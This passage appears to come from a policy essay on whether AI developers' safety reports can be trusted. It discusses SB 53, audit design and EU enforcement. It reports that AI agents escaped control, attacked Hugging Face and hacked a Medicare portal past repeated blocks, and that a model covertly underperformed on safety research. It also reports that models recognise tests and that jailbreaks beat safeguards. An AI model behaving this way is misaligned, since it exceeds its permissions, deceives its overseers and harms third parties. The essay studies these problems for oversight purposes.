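A month before the framework appeared, xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report (Fortune, 2025), although it had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. With Grok Code Fast 1, xAI did publish the awkward number and then explained it away, which at least gave critics something to check.

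### Whether any authority has acted

No authority appears to have announced action over any of these three releases. xAI's came before SB 53 was law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could test OpenAI's interpretation in court, but in February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The dispute between OpenAI and its critics over what "in conjunction with" means remains as unresolved as it was then.

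In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies supply evidence about risk and government bodies have the power to verify it. They think California still needs more capacity for evaluation. In the three disputes, companies supplied evidence without government verification.

After the attack on Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. He sued the company on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

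In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had broken its own policies and for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", although OpenAI had called it unprecedented. The court has not yet decided who is right.

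The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition law and a nuisance statute. The unfair-competition law covers misleading business statements in general, so a company can be sued over a safety claim even if no AI statute required it to make one. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI under a state law on deceptive practices, but that suit concerns ChatGPT and consumers.

xAI has gone to court as well, on the opposite side. Now called SpaceXAI, it is challenging a California law that requires summaries of training data, on the grounds that it violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could weaken other disclosure laws too.

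### What wider surveys and outside reviewers found

Watchdogs picked these cases because they looked bad, so the cases can't show how often safety reports are unreliable. Broader surveys avoid that problem, but they mostly count what companies disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores AI companies on 100 questions about their data, models and effects. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had revised the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index is better evidence of what companies omit than of whether their statements are true, because a company could earn the same point for a wrong figure as for a right one. Most companies leave out more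 than half of what the researchers look for.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts helped to write, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It found that nobody yet knew how well the frameworks worked, and that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies complied with them, as Gallagher notes. Anthropic has two frameworks, a voluntary one and a thinner one for SB 53, so a reviewer would first have to decide which to check.

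METR and a few other organisations have examined particular reports before or soon after publication. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. It agreed with the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible, though it disputed parts of the argument, which it considered weaker than they looked.

Outside review also changed how OpenAI assessed its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the models could become if somebody retrained them to cause harm. METR and other outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. If the reviewers were right about even a few of those 11, the estimate would have been less reliable without the review, even if everyone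 at OpenAI was honest.

Both companies had asked for the scrutiny, so these reviews probably give too favourable a picture of the industry. A reviewer who reads a draft and asks questions can find a bad method or a gap in the reasoning, but would find it much harder to spot a wrongly recorded result.

### How an honest report can still be wrong

The claim about biological weapons could be false even if everyone at Larch is honest, follows the framework and publishes everything, because Larch can report only what its tests found.

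A safety test can understate what a model knows if it counts refusals as wrong answers. Suppose a model trained to refuse some dangerous requests is asked 100 questions about laboratory work. It answers 49 correctly, gets 21 wrong and refuses 30. If refusals count as failures, it scores 49%. Among the questions it answered, it scores 70%, and a user who found a way around the refusals might get something closer to that. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or partly withheld 30% of its answers, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

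The choice of test matters at least as much. All the models OpenAI compared in the GPT-5.3-Codex card did worse than the median expert at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, but better than the median expert at solving virology problems. OpenAI reported both results, but a developer that had run only the first test could truthfully have written that its model fell short of experts.

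Tests of hacking have similar gaps, and OpenAI lists several in the card. One set of challenges covers only attacks that somebody planned in advance, and another covers only web applications. A third uses a simulated network with no defenders and less clutter than a real one, which probably makes the model look better at hacking than it is. Because some errors overstate the danger, a reader can't correct for them by assuming that every model is somewhat more dangerous than reported.

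Test results also depend on the testers' skill. When OpenAI hired people to break the safeguards on its Codex models, the more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported no universal attack. If OpenAI had hired only the less skilled groups, it could have truthfully reported that no one found such an attack. The testers also worked with versions that predated GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a smaller case of the problem with Deep Think. OpenAI disclosed this and thought it unlikely to change the results much.

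A newer difficulty is that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report found that this had become more common, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned a possible test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A clean result may therefore show only how the model behaves during a test, much as PIP's factory looked fine when inspectors had announced their visits.

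AI models may also do some of the developer's safety work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If Larch had used a model to write its biology questions or grade the answers, a weak test could have ended up in the report without anyone at Larch knowing it was weak.

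These problems would remain even if developers were more honest. Fixing them would require a different test, with better testers or a different way of eliciting the model's capabilities.

### When developers publish bad news

Much of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is information that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. OpenAI reported that its hired testers found six attacks that worked on every example in a set of forbidden requests. They also found 132 cases in which an automated monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a single message that got past the safeguards on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring of internal use was inadequate, an admission that became its critics' strongest evidence.

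OpenAI also disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. It deserves less credit for volunteering this, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in the week before, without knowing whose models were responsible. Once OpenAI knew, it could hardly have kept quiet for long, although governments learned of some other incidents late.

OpenAI took more burdensome steps in August. It said it could no longer rule out "Critical", its highest cybersecurity level, for a model called Astra. In July it had declined to tell Nolan whether the models in the Hugging Face attack had reached that level. It also described new monitoring that could interrupt risky activity by Astra, including during training and tests. In February it had reviewed internal use only afterwards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also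 paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote its framework. The old framework had promised a halt at the Critical level, and that promise seems to have had some effect here.

This is some evidence that the companies' reports are more than advertising, though it doesn't show that their favourable claims are true. It also makes the most detailed reports more useful than the thin ones, even when the detailed ones look worse. For example, critics could catch xAI breaking its honesty threshold only because xAI had published the 71.9% figure in its model card.

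## How default acceptance changes what developers test and write

xAI would have had less to explain if it had left that figure out. Other developers can see this too, so the way people treat today's filings affects what goes into the next ones, and even which tests developers run. The strength of the temptation depends on how much a developer gains from a favourable report and how much it loses if someone proves the report false.

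### When a false report pays

Suppose Larch runs its own trial before release and finds that its model helps novices make a biological weapon. Larch can report this and delay the launch while it builds safeguards, or it can file a false report and launch on time. The false report gains Larch G, but there is a probability p that someone proves it false, in which case Larch loses F. Its average loss from lying is p times F, so lying benefits Larch on average when G exceeds pF.

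This assumes that Larch cares only about money. Many people would refuse to lie whatever the odds, but the model shows how much the law deters people who would otherwise lie.

Let G be $50 million, an invented figure for the gain from reaching the market a few months early. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if detection were certain (p = 1), Larch would pay $1 million and come out $49 million ahead, so better enforcement can't make the violation unprofitable. It would take 50 maximum fines to cancel the gain if detection were certain, and 500 if the chance of detection were one in ten.

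The table shows the average cost of the false report for other values of p and F. The developer profits from lying wherever that cost is below $50 million.

| Chance of detection | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 60% | $600,000 | $60 million | $600 million |
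| 100% | $1 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

Suppose an audit raises the chance of catching a lie from 10% to 60%. If Larch would lose $1 million when caught, the audit adds only $500,000 to the average cost of lying. If Larch would lose $100 million, the audit adds $50 million and makes lying unprofitable. Without the audit, even the larger loss would add up to an average cost of only $10 million, which is too little to make lying unprofitable.

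A huge fine may not be an adequate substitute for audits, though a legislature might prefer one because it costs nothing to write into a bill. A $1 billion loss deters Larch if the chance of being caught is 10%, but not if it is 1%, which may be closer to the truth for a claim that takes months of work to disprove. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and a court may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine when it can't easily tell a lie from a mistake.

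### Losses other than the fine

Larch could lose much more than SB 53's fine. Hospitals might cancel their contracts. Investors who bought shares because of the safety claim could sue, and if exposing the false claim cut a $100 billion company's value by 1%, investors would lose $1 billion. People injured with the model's help could also sue, but only after the harm had happened, and they would have to connect the injury to Larch's conduct.

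Daily penalties like those in the FRONTIER Act would also raise F. At $1 million a day, a knowingly false report that stayed online for 500 days could bring a $500 million fine, enough to cancel Larch's gain at a 10% chance of detection. Because the fine grows each day, it partly makes up for slow detection, but a developer pays nothing if nobody ever finds the lie.

A court might instead take away Larch's $50 million profit from the early launch, but Larch would still keep that money whenever it escaped detection. Even with the $1 million fine added, lying would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above about 98%.

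All these losses depend on somebody finding out about the lie, perhaps from Larch's own staff. METR notes that California protects employees in the state from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of SB 53, which could include a false statement about catastrophic risk. Illinois's provision doesn't specify who may receive such a report, so it may even protect an employee who goes to the press. If ten people at Larch knew about the trial and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting the lie, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 40%, though Larch could reduce that by telling fewer people.

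### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Audits raise the chance of detection only if auditors report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured each plant's emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a full audit cost about 40,000, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Some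 auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

The researchers left 240 plants under this system and moved 233 others, chosen at random, to a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
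3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of the plants just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking implausibly low. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

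The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

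Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrank the effect by a third to a half. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

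So the experiment raised p where F was already large. An honest auditor might have affected the plants much less if the worst penalty had been small compared with the cost of cleaning up.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But auditors started reporting noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. More checking doesn't always help much, however. A companion experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubled the rate of government inspections and assigned the extra ones at random, and compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, because the regulator concentrated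 on the plants it expected to be dirtiest.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Illinois will instead let each AI developer hire its own auditor. Its rules against financial ties and result-based fees reduce the auditor's conflict of interest, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. A state agency could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

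This would be harder to do for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can examine a frontier model. The engineers repeated a reading with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, so they could easily spot a false number. Two honest experts could examine Larch's biology claim and disagree about whether the model's help was material.

### Reasons not to look

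Larch would face no choice between lying and delaying if it had never run the trial.

Suppose the trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a danger that would delay the launch, at a cost of $50 million. On average, running the trial costs Larch $17 million. If Larch gives the model a multiple-choice exam instead, it can truthfully report that its tests found no material help. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments done under Larch's own framework, so Larch can leave out a danger it never tested for without lying.

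Heavier penalties for lying can give developers more reason not to test. If a company could lose $1 billion for a false report it knew was false, but nothing for one it didn't know was false, a cautious lawyer might advise Larch not to run the trial. The FRONTIER Act, which punishes only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports, would discourage testing more than California's law, which also covers honest but unreasonable claims.

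Larch does have reasons to look for dangerous capabilities. Its engineers can't build good safeguards without knowing what the model can do, and a disaster would harm the company far more than a late launch. These reasons are weakest when the danger seems remote and a rival is about to release something better.

A legislature can also require particular tests. An official can notice that a required test is missing much more easily than prove that a completed test was poor. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring particular tests than the state laws do. As METR explains, it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release and tells signatories to provide enough access to assess the risks, including, where appropriate, access to versions of the model with few safeguards. The Code also generally expects outside evaluators to examine each new frontier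 model.

### Reasons to promise little

SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, so every specific promise exposes it to another possible fine, while a vague one is almost impossible to break. If Larch promises a trial with 200 novices and recruits only 150, it has broken its framework, but the same trial would probably satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing".

Anthropic has written separate documents for its voluntary commitments and for the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out what it would do as its models became more dangerous. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it released a Frontier Compliance Framework explaining how it would comply with it. Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so in detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

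The legal framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how Anthropic protects them from theft and responds to incidents. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and says its tiers come with no binding safeguards. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

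Anthropic said the voluntary policy would describe what the company believed best practice should be, even where this went beyond or differed from the law. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 defines the term by specific thresholds for deaths and damage.

Anthropic's explanation and Gallagher's criticism can both be right. A company that wants to experiment with ambitious promises has good reason to make them in a voluntary policy, where breaking one won't bring a fine. If California had made that policy binding, Anthropic might have cut it down to match the legal one, and the public would have lost the more detailed document. But as things stand, the law enforces the weaker set of promises.

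### When a bad finding costs too much

The voluntary policy soon changed as well. It had set capability thresholds and called for stricter safeguards at each one. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause development and release. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. If Gallagher is right about the legal framework, Anthropic could do this without changing anything it had published for California.

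Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as saying that under the old policy there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Insiders seldom volunteer that their employer faces this kind of pressure, which makes Karnofsky's account more believable. But he was also defending the new policy, and the pressure was an argument for it. Outsiders can't easily check whether the judgments were reasonable, since the people who felt the pressure were assessing their own models.

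In the model's terms, the pause commitment greatly increased G, because a favourable finding saved the developer the cost of a pause, perhaps far more than $50 million. The chance of anyone proving the finding wrong stayed the same. A strict rule can therefore make a developer's findings less reliable if the developer decides whether the rule applies.

Anthropic made at least one decision against its own interests under the old policy. In May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) says these safeguards proved affordable. The higher thresholds would have tested its honesty more, because they might have required years of delay.

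One of Anthropic's reasons for the revision was a "zone of ambiguity" in the test results. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer in this position can choose the favourable reading without lying, so penalties for false statements will do little to deter it from doing so.

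Another reason was that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, described the strongest level of protection against theft by hostile states as "currently not possible" in a report. Anthropic also said that the US government had shifted its attention from safety to competitiveness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

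Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the policy on 2 April.

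Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, compare three choices Anthropic had. It could keep its promise and fall behind when the time came to pause. It could keep the promise and then use an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, which would give it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, but worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding new reports.

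Under the change, bad news no longer stops a release by itself. This should make it easier for Anthropic to report such news, but it is also the change's main drawback. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The policy requires an outside review of the report only if it covers a model of very high capability and the public version leaves out important information.

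Blocking any model whose developer reported a serious danger would create the same problem, because developers would have a strong reason not to find one. Legislators could still block dangerous models but assign the search for dangers to an outside evaluator, who loses nothing if the launch is late.

### Why careful developers lose

Suppose Larch runs the trial and gets a good result, but launches a month later as a result. The trial and the delay cost it $12 million. A rival called Rowan gives its model the multiple-choice exam and launches on time. Both companies report that their models give no material help with biological weapons. A hospital accepts both reports and buys the cheaper model, so Larch's extra evidence doesn't affect the sale.

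Under default acceptance, few buyers read closely enough to notice that Larch's report names outside evaluators and Rowan's doesn't, so Larch may use the exam next time. Anthropic describes the same problem on a larger scale in its argument about the developers with the weakest protections.

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their products may reveal it without any law requiring them to, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers have safety grades from 1 to 5, and each can prove its grade at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 gain by disclosing theirs. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the developer with grade 3 discloses too, and then the one with grade 2. Only the developer with grade 1 has nothing to gain, and buyers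 can infer its grade from its silence.

It depends on conditions that AI filings don't meet well. Buyers must be able to trust what a developer discloses, either because they can check it or because the penalty for lying is severe. A hospital can't check Larch's trial, and SB 53's fine is too small to make lying unprofitable. Disclosure must also carry little risk, but a full account of a biology test can reveal trade secrets or help someone build a weapon.

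Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the developer has the information. Suppose there are ten developers, and five of them never tested their models. Those five have unknown grades that average 3. The other five tested theirs and got grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the developers with grades 1 and 2 stay silent along with the untested five, the silent group's average grade is about 2.6. That is better than either would get by disclosing, so they stay silent and the unravelling stops. A missing bias audit in New York City is ambiguous in the same way.

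Finally, buyers have to assume that a developer that leaves out a result is hiding a bad one. Default acceptance makes this less likely, because people who accept whatever is in the file seldom ask what is missing. The low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that the consequences of staying silent have been too small to make most companies disclose more. Independent checks would help, because Larch could then show the hospital a result confirmed by outsiders, which Rowan couldn't copy. A rule requiring every developer to state which standard tests it had not run would also help, by separating developers that never tested from those hiding a result.

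### Making it cheaper to confess

A state could also encourage developers to correct their own reports. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that lower penalties for people who report their own violations can improve enforcement.

Suppose Larch has filed a false report and has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case it would lose $100 million. Staying silent costs it $10 million on average. If the state offers a fine of slightly less than $10 million to any company that comes forward, Larch does better by confessing. The offer barely increases the temptation to lie, since a lie still costs about $10 million. The state saves the money it would have spent investigating Larch and can spend it looking for companies that stay silent.

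The offer works only if silence remains risky and the state controls most of what Larch would lose. Under SB 53, the state controls very little of it. Suppose $1 million of Larch's $100 million loss is the fine and the other $99 million is cancelled contracts and damages. Even if California waived the whole fine, confessing would cost Larch $99 million for certain, while silence would cost $10 million on average. Larch could avoid much of that loss by reporting confidentially to an agency, but hospitals would go on relying on the false claim.

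A company can also admit only what it knows, so the discount can't get Larch to disclose a danger it chose not to test for. Anthropic's old policy discouraged admissions, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could cost more than denying it. Lawmakers can only partly fix this. They can waive Larch's fine if it admits that its model helps people make biological weapons, but they can't sensibly waive the safeguards, which may cost far more than the fine.

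## Who can prove a filing wrong

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told an Australian government agency that one of the company's AI agents had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. The agency had apparently not noticed. It could check part of OpenAI's account because it ran the portal, but it depended on the company's records for the rest. People who want to prove a safety filing false are usually in a worse position, because the developer holds almost all the evidence.

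### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated blocks, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

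OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after that, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government then made the breach public, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

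OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia could test the weakness on its own server and look there for traces of the agent. But only OpenAI had the full record of what the agent had tried, so even the "supporting evidence" it offered would come from the company whose conduct was in question.

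A reporting deadline would have been of limited help. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery, so a similar Australian rule would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, but it would not have affected the first 54 days. The rule might not have applied at all, because the incidents that developers must report in California, as METR lists them, mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

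### The Commission's AI Office

Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to hand over this kind of evidence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that increase in steps. The office can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk and, in extreme cases, to withdraw or recall the model.

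A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

The evaluation procedure would make it hard for Larch to prepare for inspectors the way PIP did. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. They can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the officials do. An evaluator could therefore repeat Larch's biology tests on the real model without letting Larch see the questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep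 a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

So far, the office seems to have used only its power to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

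OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations, had already supplied documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent both companies requests. The office therefore did not accept the documents by default.

The law may not cover all the evidence, however. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers say this puts the tests in which the agents escaped beyond the office's powers, Constantin reports. Legal experts raised similar doubts in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied to such doubts that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

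The exemption fits an unreleased prototype better than a model already on sale, and the attack on Hugging Face involved both an unreleased model and OpenAI's flagship. If the lawyers are right, a developer could refuse to explain what went wrong in its tests while relying on other tests to show that its model is safe.

The office is also short of people. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to Parliament quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit's staff at 36 in July. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request, and the unit also has to read model reports and investigate incidents. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise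 general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

Lack of money is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million Britain's AI institute started with, and that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the institute. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was recruiting more people as enforcement started. The Commission can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, but most of them have academic jobs.

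To fine Larch over its biology tests, the Commission would probably have to prove a breach, as it does in competition cases. Fining Larch for lying in reply to a request would be easier, because the act makes a misleading answer punishable in itself. The office would have to show that the answer was untrue, but not that the model was dangerous.

### National authorities and California

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most job screeners like Alder's. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the authorities will be able to demand the technical documentation and the data that Alder used to train and test its tool. They will also be able to get the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.

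With the test data, an authority could run the screener on the same applications and compare the error rates with those in Alder's file. This would probably take days, whereas a biology trial takes months. Applicants who suspect a breach can complain to the authority, which gives it a reason to investigate. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement also depends on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

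California's attorney general can subpoena documents and question witnesses before suing anyone, as Rob Bonta did in the investigation of OpenAI. A subpoena could reveal results that Larch omitted from its report, but SB 53 doesn't authorize the state to enter the company and test its model. If Larch never ran a proper trial, the state would have to pay for one or rely on someone else's. Bonta would then have to persuade a court that the claim was materially false or misleading, and might also have to show that Larch had no reasonable grounds for it.

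The Office of Emergency Services has much less power to investigate. Under SB 53, both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office, but the university group's finding doesn't count as one if nobody has been harmed. The office also holds Larch's confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't let it demand the test results behind them.

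### People inside the company

A tester who watched Larch's novices succeed already knows what the AI Office might need months to discover. The tester doesn't have to prove that the filing is false to be protected from retaliation under SB 53.

Legal protection for employees who report a danger depends on their job and what they report. METR explains that employees responsible for assessing or managing risk are protected when they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague responsible for risk. Other employees in California are protected when they report a breach of the law. Suppose a sales manager at Larch learns that an unreleased model is dangerous, but Larch has made no false statement about it and has followed its framework. The law may not protect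 the manager for reporting the danger.

Illinois gives risk staff more places to report, including the attorney general's workplace hotline and the state's emergency management agency. In the EU, employees whose contracts fall under EU law can rely on the Whistleblowing Directive, and the AI Office has launched a confidential reporting tool. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate. But the leading developers probably employ most of their safety testers outside the EU, where the directive doesn't help them.

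The law also makes it easier to prove retaliation. If an EU worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered at work, the directive presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Under SB 53, a risk employee who proves that their report contributed to their dismissal wins unless Larch shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators have shifted the burden of proof to developers on how they treat whistleblowers, but not on whether their safety claims are true.

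An insider's word may not be enough to prove Larch's claim false, especially if the company says the insider is a disappointed employee who misunderstood the trial. But an insider can still tell investigators what to look for. If a tester gives the AI Office the date of the trial, the office can ask about that specific trial, and Larch can't leave it out of its answer without risking a fine. Contractors who come forward may not have the same protection as employees, though.

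### People whom a model has injured

Suppose an amateur uses Larch's model to grow a dangerous bacterium and accidentally infects a neighbour. The neighbour suffers permanent lung damage and sues Larch for €2 million. Larch replies that, according to its report, the model gives no material help with growing dangerous bacteria. What the neighbour must prove depends on where the case takes place.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The neighbour must prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that Larch was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as people may reasonably expect. Larch's report could count against it, because a court considers how a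 maker presents its product and might conclude that Larch had led people to expect a model that wouldn't help with pathogens.

Once the neighbour has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order Larch to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also make Larch present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is several million lines of logs.

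The court must presume that the model was defective if any of these is true:

- Larch fails to disclose the evidence.
- The neighbour shows that the model broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The neighbour shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

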